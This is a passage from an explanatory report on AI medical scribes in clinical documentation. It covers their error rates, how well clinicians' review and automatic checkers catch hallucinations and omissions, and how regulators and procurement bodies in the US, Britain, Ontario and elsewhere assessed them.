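Only the last of these audits certainly covers recent products. Biro and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues tested scribes from the summer of 2024 or earlier. Asgari and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, which newer models have long since replaced. Most of the products in Ha and colleagues' test relied on older language-processing software instead of large language models. The VHA's tools came from a competition it sponsored, so they are older than the paper. Contracts also prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual vendors.

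Newer models probably make fewer errors of some kinds, but these audits can't show how much the products have improved, because none repeated an old test on a new version. The census only shows that errors were still common in 2026. Changes to a product can also reduce or add errors even when the underlying model stays the same. In Asgari and colleagues' study, one series of prompt changes cut major omissions from 61 to none, while an attempt to extract facts first produced more errors of every kind than a simpler prompt. Fox and colleagues could not find a version number for any of the three products they tested, so they could only date their results, and a hospital can't check whether the scribe it uses today is the version they tested.

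## Does the clinician's review catch the errors?

The error rates above are for drafts, and the usual response is that a clinician must read, correct and sign each draft before it enters the record. Fox and colleagues begin their census with this reassurance. According to TechTarget, the researchers who ran the VHA comparison also recommended treating AI notes as drafts that need a clinician's review. The argument has considerable merit because the clinician was in the room, knows what the patient's symptoms might mean, and can usually see the transcript next to the draft.

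Whether this is enough depends on how many errors the review catches:

$$\text{signed notes with an error} = \text{drafts with an error} \times (1 - \text{share of errors corrected})$$

In the 2024 pilot at Davis, physicians reported potentially serious errors in 5.3% of drafts. At that rate, a clinician who records 28 visits a week and corrects nine in ten of these errors would sign a note containing one about once every seven weeks. If she corrected only one in three, she would sign about one such note a week.

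Few studies have examined edited notes, so the evidence on the share of errors clinicians catch comes mostly from simulations and similar tasks. Some of it is encouraging. *For the record* cites research on notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often leaves garbled words that look wrong on the page, while a language model's mistakes tend to read as smoothly as the rest of the note.

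*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) studied a situation closer to that of AI scribes. An experimental AI system called g-AMIE wrote up consultations, and supervising physicians edited and authorised its notes. The AI invented statements about as often as the human comparison groups did, and the physicians consistently corrected them. The evidence for those corrections comes from a qualitative review, not a count of errors caught and missed. The physicians' job was also to supervise, whereas a doctor signing notes in clinic often has another patient waiting.

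### When researchers plant errors

The most direct test is to put known errors into drafts and see whether clinicians notice them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes such a test of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, run by researchers at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

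At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

A clinician using a scribe has an advantage over these physicians, because she heard the conversation that the note describes. But errors were unusually common in the experiment, at four drafts in 18, and people tend to check less carefully when errors are rare. The researchers suspect that the good drafts made the physicians less careful even at that error rate. Medical Economics mentions no comparison group that wrote replies from scratch, so we don't know how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without a misleading draft.

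Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Black Box Warning* cites a study from before modern AI in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

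Reading a mammogram requires difficult judgement, while checking a note mostly requires remembering what somebody said, so these experiments probably overstate how often a doctor would accept a wrong plan that she had just explained to the patient. They may better predict how often she would miss errors in details she barely noticed, such as a dose the patient mentioned in passing. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warned about automation bias in its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, according to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026).

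### Are omissions harder to catch?

An omission leaves the reader nothing to check, as the invented note about the dizzy patient showed. *For the record* argues that this makes omissions harder to catch. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues the same but does not test it.

The argument clearly holds for AI reviewers, which catch omissions less reliably than added or altered statements. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error and asked language models to score each note against the transcript. Across eight ways of asking, the models gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. A model that couldn't tell the notes apart would score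 the flawed one lower about half the time.

The evidence on people is thinner and doesn't show the same gap. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of factual errors. This is evidently the experiment with patients' messages, so the comparison is based on four errors. The omissions were warnings missing from the replies, and the physicians could have worked them out from the patients' messages. A doctor reading a scribe's draft has no such cue for a symptom that the draft left out.

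Clinicians can miss omissions even with the source open. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewing AI summaries of medical text without assistance found 50.4% of the omissions. The reviewers were three of the paper's co-authors, who presumably knew that the study focused on omissions.

It is unclear whether people find omissions harder to catch than wrong statements. But drafts contain more omissions than hallucinations, so even if clinicians caught both at the same rate, more omissions would end up in signed notes.

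### Careful reading uses up the time saved

*For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. Logs from the 3,442 physicians mentioned earlier show that scribe users spent 5.3 minutes on each note before they had the tool. A clinician who edited every draft as thoroughly as those in the simulations would save very little time.

Research on AI-drafted answers to patients suggests the same. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors took an average of 50.2 seconds to edit a draft and 52.0 seconds to write the answer themselves. Any time the drafts save must therefore come mostly from those doctors send unchanged. Doctors most often corrected answers by deleting redundant detail, which they did in 63 of 84 corrected answers. They fixed incorrect or ambiguous content in 27. One complained of "a maze of information in the AI answers". TechTarget's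 *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, though the researchers said reviewing and editing might offset this.

The time saved per visit is small for scribes too. Rotenstein and colleagues reported a saving of 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or about one minute a visit if each visit takes half an hour. One more minute of checking per visit would cancel it. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, physicians who distrusted their scribe said the long reviews it required reduced the efficiency gains. Most of the others described their approach as "trust but verify", but some admitted they probably trusted the tool more than they should. One assumed it was accurate in languages the physician didn't speak and so couldn't check.

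### What physicians' edits can show

Vendors' logs record how much of each draft the clinician changes. In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Physicians' individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In Harvey and colleagues' study in Hawaii, clinicians reported on 494 of their own notes. They said 21.1% had needed no edits and 83.6% had needed changes to less than a quarter of the text.

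These figures don't suggest that clinicians usually sign without looking. The Davis physicians gave a perfect score to 68% of the drafts they rated but left only 14.9% of notes unedited, so many of their edits must have been stylistic. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) similarly concludes that clinicians mainly shorten and reorganise drafts, though a small group makes minimal changes.

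Some edits do show close reading. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that when clinicians replaced text, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. A doctor who changes "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" has thought about what the sentence means. British GPs report correcting very different amounts. Of the 141 users Blease and colleagues surveyed, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation their scribe produced, and 16% said they corrected 10% or less.

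The largest set of editing data comes from the academic health network that Aslim and colleagues studied. When physicians kept an AI note, they left 83% of its text unchanged on average. That average covers only the drafts they considered good enough to use.

Physicians appear to have rejected many drafts. Aslim and colleagues write that physicians retained the AI note in 29% of sessions, but their results table describes a yes-or-no marker for each physician in each month. The table's standard deviation of 0.45 matches that of a yes-or-no variable with a mean of 0.29, so the 29% may be the share of months in which a physician kept any AI note. Physicians used the scribe in 71% of months, so under either interpretation much of what it produced was not kept as a note in the record. Some physicians may have copied parts of a draft by hand without the system counting it as kept.

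Physicians apparently relied on the scribe more as they gained experience. Compared with a physician's first month, the chance of keeping a note was 4.5 percentage points higher after two to five months and 11.5 points higher after six to twelve. The share of text accepted without changes was 4.0 and 10.8 points higher at those stages.

The estimated rise in accepted text may be too large. The paper's monthly charts show acceptance at 80% to 85% as soon as physicians got access and roughly flat afterwards, yet the estimated rise for primary care physicians is 30.5 points, which would take acceptance past 100%. Only 10,004 of the 27,639 observations in the calculation come from after physicians got access, so it must include earlier months, when acceptance was zero by definition. Those zeros could produce part of the rise.

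If reliance did grow, there are two possible explanations. One is that physicians learn to say their findings aloud and record more of the visit (about three more minutes per note after six months), so the drafts improve and need fewer changes. Aslim and colleagues favour this explanation, though they also mention that the mix of visits and physicians may have changed. The other is that the drafts are no better, but physicians read them less carefully after months of seeing mostly good ones.

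Editing data alone can't separate the two, as an invented example shows:

| | First month | After a year, justified trust | After a year, weaker scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of errors corrected | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Notes with a correction | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Signed notes with an error | 5% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

Corrections would fall by half in both of the last two columns, so the editing logs would look the same, but one hospital would have five times as many wrong notes as the other.

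To tell whether the drafts are improving or physicians are checking them less carefully, researchers would need to compare the draft and the signed note with the recording, for the same physicians when they start and a year later. The network deletes its recordings after 30 days, so researchers would have to plan the comparison in advance. Planting errors in simulated drafts for both new and experienced users would be cheaper. Logs of how long each draft stays open would also help, since review time that falls faster than the drafts improve would suggest weaker scrutiny.

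Sorting edits by purpose would at least separate corrections from style changes. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) has started to do this with 30,000 US encounters from 2023 to 2026, splitting each physician's changes into the smallest pieces that each have a single purpose. But this covers only the errors that physicians noticed.

### Comments on 467 of 50,123 visits

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) lets physicians comment on a draft note inside the scribe app. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed physicians' written comments on Abridge's notes between June 2024 and October 2025. The 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 encounters and left written comments on 467 of them (0.93%). All the comments came from 55 physicians.

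The researchers set aside 77 comments that had nothing to do with safety and used software to group the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, 72 comments (18.5%), was about medication errors such as misspelled names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering a drug. A group of 59 (15.1%) was mostly about poorly documented discussions, including those about the risks and benefits of surgery, and a group of 37 (9.5%) was about statements attributed to the wrong person or similar mix-ups. Some of the 390 were complaints about wording and layout that have little to do with safety.

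These shares depend on who commented as well as on how the scribe performed. One physician wrote 151 of the 467 comments, nearly a third. The second-largest group, 67 comments about sleep medicine, appears to come mostly from a single specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine.

The safety comments don't show that more than 99% of the notes were fine. If drafts at UCSF had potentially serious errors as often as those at Davis, there would have been about 2,650 of them, nearly seven times the number of safety comments. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians may correct an error without reporting it. Like the star ratings, the comments cover only what physicians notice, so they miss errors that got through the review, including any in drafts that nobody read.

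UCSF also surveyed users of several vendors' scribes, and 279 physicians gave 428 free-text answers. Some praised accurate notes that needed little editing, while others described extensive editing, wrong immunisation records and invented diagnoses. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

### Links, prompts and automatic checkers

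Aslim and colleagues describe Abridge's links from note to transcript but don't report how often physicians use them or how many errors physicians find with them. The links don't help physicians find omissions.

A hospital could also require clinicians to confirm that they have read the note. UCSF has no technical means of checking whether they have, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine there, asked whether he would be fully attentive to the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones, and answered, "If I'm human, the answer is no." No trial seems to have shown that a prompt at sign-off makes clinicians read more carefully, and they could easily start clicking through it without reading. Wachter suggests colouring the text instead, green where the system is certain and yellow where it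 couldn't make out a word or found a contradiction. That would direct attention to misheard drug names but not to omissions, which leave no text to colour, and clinicians might skip the green text.

Another approach is to have a second AI model check the draft. Fox and colleagues' company, Composo, had deployed a checker that was explicitly told not to count omissions as errors. Removing that instruction didn't help. The researchers got much better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one. If 18% of drafts had an omission, as at Davis, 1,000 drafts would produce about 66 correct flags and 51 false alarms, and the checker would miss 114 drafts with omissions.

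Flags can also point the clinician to particular passages. When Bedi and colleagues showed clinicians the passages that software considered important and probably missing, the share of omissions that either the software or the clinician identified rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, an increase that was not statistically significant, and the study covered just 75 reviews. To catch nearly nine in ten omissions in a set of doctor-patient conversations, the software had to flag 29% of the transcript's sentences for the doctor to reread.

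Even a good omission finder raises many flags that clinicians dismiss. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested one on AI summaries of 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten flags for each summary. At least one of them considered 56.4% of the flags meaningful, but both considered only 28.4% meaningful.

### The patient's own account

All of these safeguards compare the note with the transcript or the clinician's memory, and some of what matters in a visit may be in neither. In September 2026, Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh published a review of how organisations are introducing AI scribes. They screened 1,333 search results and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical studies.

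Their main concern is that the notes favour clinical facts over the patient's own story, such as how the illness affects her life and what worries her. The scribe removes small talk, which can be informative, and a microphone doesn't capture gestures, facial expressions or a meaningful silence. *For the record* also cites research in which speech recognition often misheard or dropped "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's only answer to a question about symptoms.

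Patients may also say less about drug use, domestic violence or mental health when they know that software is recording them. The clinician can't add information that the patient never gave, and has no reason to suspect that it is missing.

The reviewers also point out that writing a note helps clinicians reason about the case and remember it. The University of Edinburgh's announcement mentions clinicians who didn't recognise their own notes, or the patient at the next visit. Wachter said that typing used to remind him in mid-sentence of questions he hadn't asked. If scribes weaken clinicians' memory of a visit, they also weaken the main protection against omissions.

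The evidence for this part of the review is thin. Seuren and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of risks draws largely on editorials and opinion pieces, and they didn't search preprints. The reports about forgotten patients are anecdotes, and doctors who wrote their own notes also forgot patients. The reviewers say nobody has established whether patients' stories are lost more often from AI-written notes than from notes typed by hurried doctors.

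### Errors in signed notes

Published accounts of errors that got past the clinician are mostly anecdotes. MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* takes its title from a patient's plea and quotes health workers responding on Reddit. One claimed that every patient chart they had seen contained clinically relevant inaccuracies. A neurologist wrote that he doesn't use a scribe because checking its notes is more work than writing his own short ones. These posts show that some people believe wrong notes are reaching the record, but they don't show how many. Charts also contained mistakes long before scribes were introduced.

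Like the UCSF comments, formal incident reports would include only errors that someone noticed. The clinician who signed the note has already missed the error, so usually the patient or another clinician who knows the facts has to find it. An invented allergy may stay in the chart for years before it affects a prescription. By then the recording will probably be gone, so nobody can check whether the patient reported the allergy or the software added it.

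## What did buyers and regulators check first?

Regulators checked very little before ambient scribes went on sale. In the United States, and explicitly in Britain since July 2026, software that only drafts a note for a clinician to review generally falls outside the law on medical devices. That left the checking to buyers, who mostly asked about data security, links to the record system, and whether clinicians liked the tool. Ontario's procurement agency also had bidders produce notes from two test recordings, but accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, and all 20 products it approved made mistakes.

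### When is a scribe a medical device?

A product is legally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A scribe's legal status therefore depends on what the vendor designs and advertises it to do, and very little on how often its notes are wrong.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, six years before ChatGPT. The act excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. It also excludes electronic patient record software, as long as the maker does not intend it to interpret or analyse the record. Developers can check their product against a questionnaire on the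 FDA's website, where *Step 2* classifies software that only provides administrative support as "likely not a device".

A scribe that turns a conversation into a draft note fits these exclusions fairly well, although Congress wrote them before language models could do this. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* gives the agency's nonbinding reading of them. A vendor whose product falls outside the device definition doesn't need FDA clearance and doesn't have to show the agency accuracy data or report errors to it as a device maker.

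Scribes that suggest a diagnosis or treatment face a stricter test, because they count as clinical decision support. The Cures Act exempts such software only if it meets four conditions. Roughly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, calls the updates incremental.

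This distinction matters for products such as Epic's, which queue orders for the clinician to approve. If the doctor said "start losartan", the order is a form of transcription, but if the software inferred from the conversation that the patient needs a blood test, the order is a recommendation. Bass, Berry & Sims, another law firm, points out that the FDA may also claim authority over a product because of its labels or advertisements.

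On 29 July 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) drew a similar line much more explicitly. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples. Five are not devices: tools that transcribe a visit, summarise it, sort its contents into structured lists, suggest codes for conditions that someone named, or draft a letter. A clinician reviews the output of all five. The other four are devices, including a scribe with an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses and one that files its own notes and orders tests without anyone's approval.

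Whether a scribe counts as a medical device can depend on what its vendor claims. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes that do nothing more than summarise the conversation. Only one is a device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer doesn't exempt a product if the vendor's website or sales presentations make medical claims.

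It is harder to tell whether a scribe that suggests codes is a medical device. In the invented visit at the start, nobody said "hypertension", so a tool that suggested a code for it would be deducing a diagnosis from the drugs, which goes beyond the MHRA's example of a non-device. But a scribe that invents a diagnosis by accident doesn't become a device for that reason alone, because the MHRA doesn't treat unintended output as a new purpose in itself.

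This approach is defensible because an accurate summary contains no new medical judgement, and the regulator can concentrate on products that influence treatment directly. It is harder to defend if clinicians miss many of the errors, since all five non-device examples rely on their review. The MHRA tells manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucinations through design before relying on warnings. However, the guidance does not cover its approach to non-device products, so that advice has little force for the scribes most clinicians use.

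If a scribe counts as a medical device in Britain, its risk class determines who checks it. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest class, declare that their own products meet the requirements and register them. An approved outside body must certify devices in Class IIa and above.

Canada and Australia use roughly the same boundary for what counts as a medical device. Health Canada's 2019 guidance on medical software also excludes administrative support and electronic patient records. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration does not regulate a scribe that only records and transcribes, but a scribe that proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician didn't mention is a medical device and has to be on the national register before sale.

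The position in the European Union is less settled. Its 2017 regulation puts software in at least Class IIa if it provides information that professionals use to decide on diagnosis or treatment. This could be read to include a visit summary, because the next doctor will act on it, or to exclude it, because the summary only records what people said. EU device rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so the same scribe could need a certificate from an outside body there but not in England.

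### How Ontario scored its bidders

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, set up a list of approved AI scribes that took effect on 27 April 2025. It designed the selection process with advice from the Ministry of Health, the provincial agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. Clinics and hospitals may still buy products that aren't on the list. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published by the Auditor General of Ontario in May 2026, describes in unusual detail how the agency chose the scribes.

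In the first stage, vendors had to attest that their products met certain requirements, including security controls and the ability to write comprehensive notes. Those that did so moved to the second stage, where evaluators scored them out of 530 points:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
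| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 12% | 45 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats, templates and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Outside security audit (SOC 2 Type 2) | 20 | 4% | 7 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
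| **Total** | **530** | | **405** |

The pass mark was 371, or 70%, with no minimum for any single criterion. A bidder could therefore score nothing for the accuracy of its notes (20 points), system security controls (63) and bias controls (10), and still reach

$$530 - 20 - 63 - 10 = 437$$

A vendor that also lost the points for the outside audit and the threat and privacy assessments would still have 407. We don't know whether any vendor passed with a zero, because the audit gives only averages. But the average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 points for accuracy, and would have passed easily with the remaining 393.

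Presence in Ontario counted for far more than accuracy. This criterion covered a company's ownership, headquarters, local partnerships and experience in the province. The other criteria added up to 371 points, which was also the pass mark, so a company with no presence in Ontario could pass only with a perfect score on everything else. A company with full marks for presence needed only 212 of those 371 points, or 57%. Governments have legitimate reasons to favour local firms, but this weighting meant a mediocre scribe from Toronto could beat an excellent one from abroad. Agreeing to sign the standard contract unchanged also earned more than two and a half times as many points as accuracy.

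Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together weighted them appropriately. This is a fair defence for security and privacy, because the scored criteria for privacy, legal controls, bias and security add up to 223 points, or 42% of the total. It is much less convincing for accuracy, because the mandatory stage relied on vendors' own word that their notes were comprehensive, and the accuracy test, worth 20 points, was the only check on that claim.

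### Two recordings and 40 notes

For that test, Supply Ontario gave all the vendors the same two simulated recordings of a consultation. The vendors produced the notes offline, sent them in, and signed a statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then checked the notes for accuracy and completeness.

All 20 approved products made at least one error. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine added things nobody had said, such as "no masses found", a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of their two notes, and six of those did so in both.

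The other figures count products, so they are hard to compare with the error rates in the independent audits. If 12 products got the drug wrong in one or both of their notes, between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes (30% to 60%) had a wrong drug. That is extremely high, and Ha and colleagues' test of six scribes used in Canadian primary care found no wrong drug names. Perhaps one of Ontario's two recordings contained a name that is hard for speech recognition, and many products failed on that same word, but two recordings are too few to tell whether that or poor products explains the errors.

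Supply Ontario's procedure should have made the products look better than they were, because it didn't include a live demonstration. A vendor could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result, or corrected it without saying so. Every approved vendor still submitted notes with errors, which suggests that vendors either followed the rules or missed the same kinds of mistakes that busy clinicians miss.

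The results describe products from before the list took effect in April 2025, and newer versions may do better. For judging the procurement, it matters more that the evaluators had these results before Supply Ontario approved the vendors. The agency had evidence that 12 products could name the wrong drug, but its scoring system gave that evidence almost no influence on the decision.

OntarioMD told doctors to review the notes, but the scribes didn't have to include a step where doctors confirm they have done so. That left the doctors' review as the main protection against errors the province already knew about.

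### Missing security documents

Supply Ontario asked vendors for security documents or a date by which they could provide them. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted no recognised outside assurance, meaning a SOC report (an independent audit of a company's controls) or certification under ISO 27001 or HITRUST. Five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents.

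Evaluators checked whether a vendor had sent its SOC 2 Type 2 report on time and whether the report noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered risks specific to AI. Supply Ontario also accepted vendors' word that they stored and processed data in Canada. It asked vendors to describe their processes for addressing bias but not to provide test results, even though a scribe that mishears some accents could leave some patients with worse notes.

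According to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, vendors had to provide at least one recognised security certification, which is hard to reconcile with the audit. The option of giving a date instead may explain the difference, but a doctor reading that page would reasonably assume that every approved vendor had a certificate. The page now lists 29 vendors, up from the 20 in the audit.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes and study health technology, argue that this reliance on vendors' claims was more serious than the hallucinations that made headlines. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, they write that physicians had assurances that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". They also mention an Investigative Journalism Foundation report that one approved vendor had published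 testimonials from doctors who don't exist. Their argument is persuasive because a clinic that would have asked a vendor for its audit report may not bother if it thinks the province has already read it.

Having no list would not have been safer, though. The auditor also describes a breach at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, before the list existed. An unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information discussed at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

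All five recommendations about scribes were for Supply Ontario. It agreed to set minimum scores in future AI procurements, to require bias test results, and to explore whether scribes could make clinicians confirm they have reviewed a note. It promised only to "consider" live demonstrations. All its current scribe contracts now require an annual SOC 2 Type 2 report. The Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which is responsible for the government's AI policy, accepted all five recommendations made to it, but these concerned other matters, such as which AI websites civil servants can open.

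### England's rules, and who followed them

NHS England, which runs the country's National Health Service, published its first national guidance on scribes on 27 April 2025, the day Ontario's list took effect. The guidance treated tools that produce summaries for a medical purpose as medical devices, according to Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*. By June, NHS England held that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least Class I medical device status, as SSLMCs, a group of committees representing GPs, told its members.

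Ontario's Auditor General cited the Class I rule as an example of how another country had tried to reduce errors. The rule added legal duties but no outside test of the notes, because makers of Class I devices assess their own products. It was closer to Ontario's self-attestation than to an independent check.

England did ask much more of local buyers. Under the current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a hospital or practice must:

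- appoint a clinical safety officer and write a safety case, with a log of possible hazards;
- assess the risks to patients' data;
- obtain the supplier's own safety file;
- limit any pilot to four months, and not use it as a way around the rules;
- audit the notes for accuracy once the tool is in use, with monitoring data that it collects independently of the manufacturer.

The guidance also advises buyers to check that the product works for people with different accents. If hospitals followed all of the guidance, England would have some of the best evidence on scribes in the world. But each buyer has to do the work itself, and a small GP practice has few people who can write a safety case. The guidance suggests that these practices ask their regional health board for help.

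Many clinicians hadn't waited for their organisation to commission a scribe. In the survey by Derksen and colleagues, only 26% of the GPs using one said their practice had commissioned it. In June 2025, Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS bodies telling them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that didn't meet the standards. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reported his warning that such products could compromise clinical safety and lead to data breaches.

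Taken literally, the letter would have ruled out most of the market. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of products marketed in Britain in November 2025, found 118 scribes, only nine of which explicitly claimed Class I status. Nine is a minimum, because some of the others may have registered without advertising it, but a GP comparing scribes online usually could not have told from the advertising whether a product met the rule.

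### A registry that checked whether forms were complete

NHS England's next step was a national list of suppliers. Its notice *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, first published in October 2025, set out what companies had to submit, including proof of Class I registration, a completed assessment against the NHS's technology standards, evidence of benefit in the NHS, and a document about the product's accuracy, limits and bias. Case studies counted as evidence of benefit. Suppliers also had to send a pre-recorded video of no more than three minutes to demonstrate each function.

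NHS England's procurement team checked each application for completeness, usually within two weeks. It did not run the software, and it told buyers that it endorsed none of the suppliers. Ontario's evaluators did read notes the products had generated, though England's process was stricter about documents. Neither required a minimum level of accuracy.

The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 of the more than 100 suppliers thought to be selling to the NHS, according to Patient Safety Learning. It reopened to applications in February, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers by October. The local NHS organisation remains responsible for all assurance.

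NHS England's launch announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), was much more confident. It urged NHS organisations to use the registry and suggested that scribes could save two or three minutes per consultation. Its main evidence was a study sponsored by NHS England and led by Great Ormond Street Hospital at nine London sites. Across more than 17,000 encounters, clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

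An 8.2% cut saves about 49 seconds of a ten-minute appointment. It would save two minutes only if the appointment lasted more than 24 minutes, though clinicians may also save time on notes they would have written afterwards. All three results measure time or throughput. The announcement describes the tools as accurate but gives no error rate.

### Britain drops the Class I rule

In July 2026, MHRA guidance removed the central requirement of NHS England's policy, Class I registration, for scribes in Great Britain that only transcribe and summarise for a clinician's review. On the same day, NHS England updated the registry notice, removing Class I registration and evidence of safety monitoring after sale from the list of what suppliers must demonstrate. The notice's opening paragraph still requires suppliers to hold Class I status, which contradicts the updated list.

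The change removed a safeguard, even though Class I involved no outside test. Makers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but makers of ordinary scribes now have no such duty under device law. They still have to meet the NHS's clinical safety standard, which covers all digital health products, so The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* overstates the gap when it reports that the tools have no England-wide oversight.

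It isn't clear how much that regulator was hearing about problems with scribes before. HSJ reported that the MHRA's "yellow card" system for reporting safety problems received only five reports about scribes in the 12 months to early May 2026. They concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. Experts told HSJ they had expected more, and that many providers didn't know about the system or were too busy to use it. GPs probably used scribes in millions of consultations over that period, and drafts contain errors far more often than five reports would suggest.

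The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English health care, has since begun an investigation into scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* concludes from early inquiries that adoption is accelerating while the safety implications are "not fully understood". It also finds that national work has focused more on efficiency than on risk to patients. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027, more than two years after the first national guidance.

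In place of device regulation, NHS England and the MHRA sent hospital leaders a list of things to check. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) asks boards to make sure that users review every output and understand that it may be inaccurate, and that contracts let the hospital audit the supplier and deal with new risks, including when the AI model changes. It also lists automation bias as a risk that organisations should consider. The contract terms could be the most useful part because they would let a hospital retest a scribe after an update, which it can't do if the vendor doesn't disclose the change. Fox and colleagues couldn't find a version number for any of the three products in their 2026 census.

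The same letter promised national help with adoption, starting in outpatient clinics. This would include advice on contracts and a centre of excellence to spread what works. The letter also told NHS organisations that any scribe they buy, whatever its legal status, should connect to their record system.

In July 2026, NHS England Midlands chose Heidi as the sole supplier for a framework covering 1,239 GP practices and 15 hospital and community trusts with more than 70,000 clinicians (Robinson, 2026, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*). The regional approach addresses the problem of small practices having to write their own safety cases. One trust, Dudley, helped build the safety case and the business case for the whole region so others wouldn't have to start from scratch.

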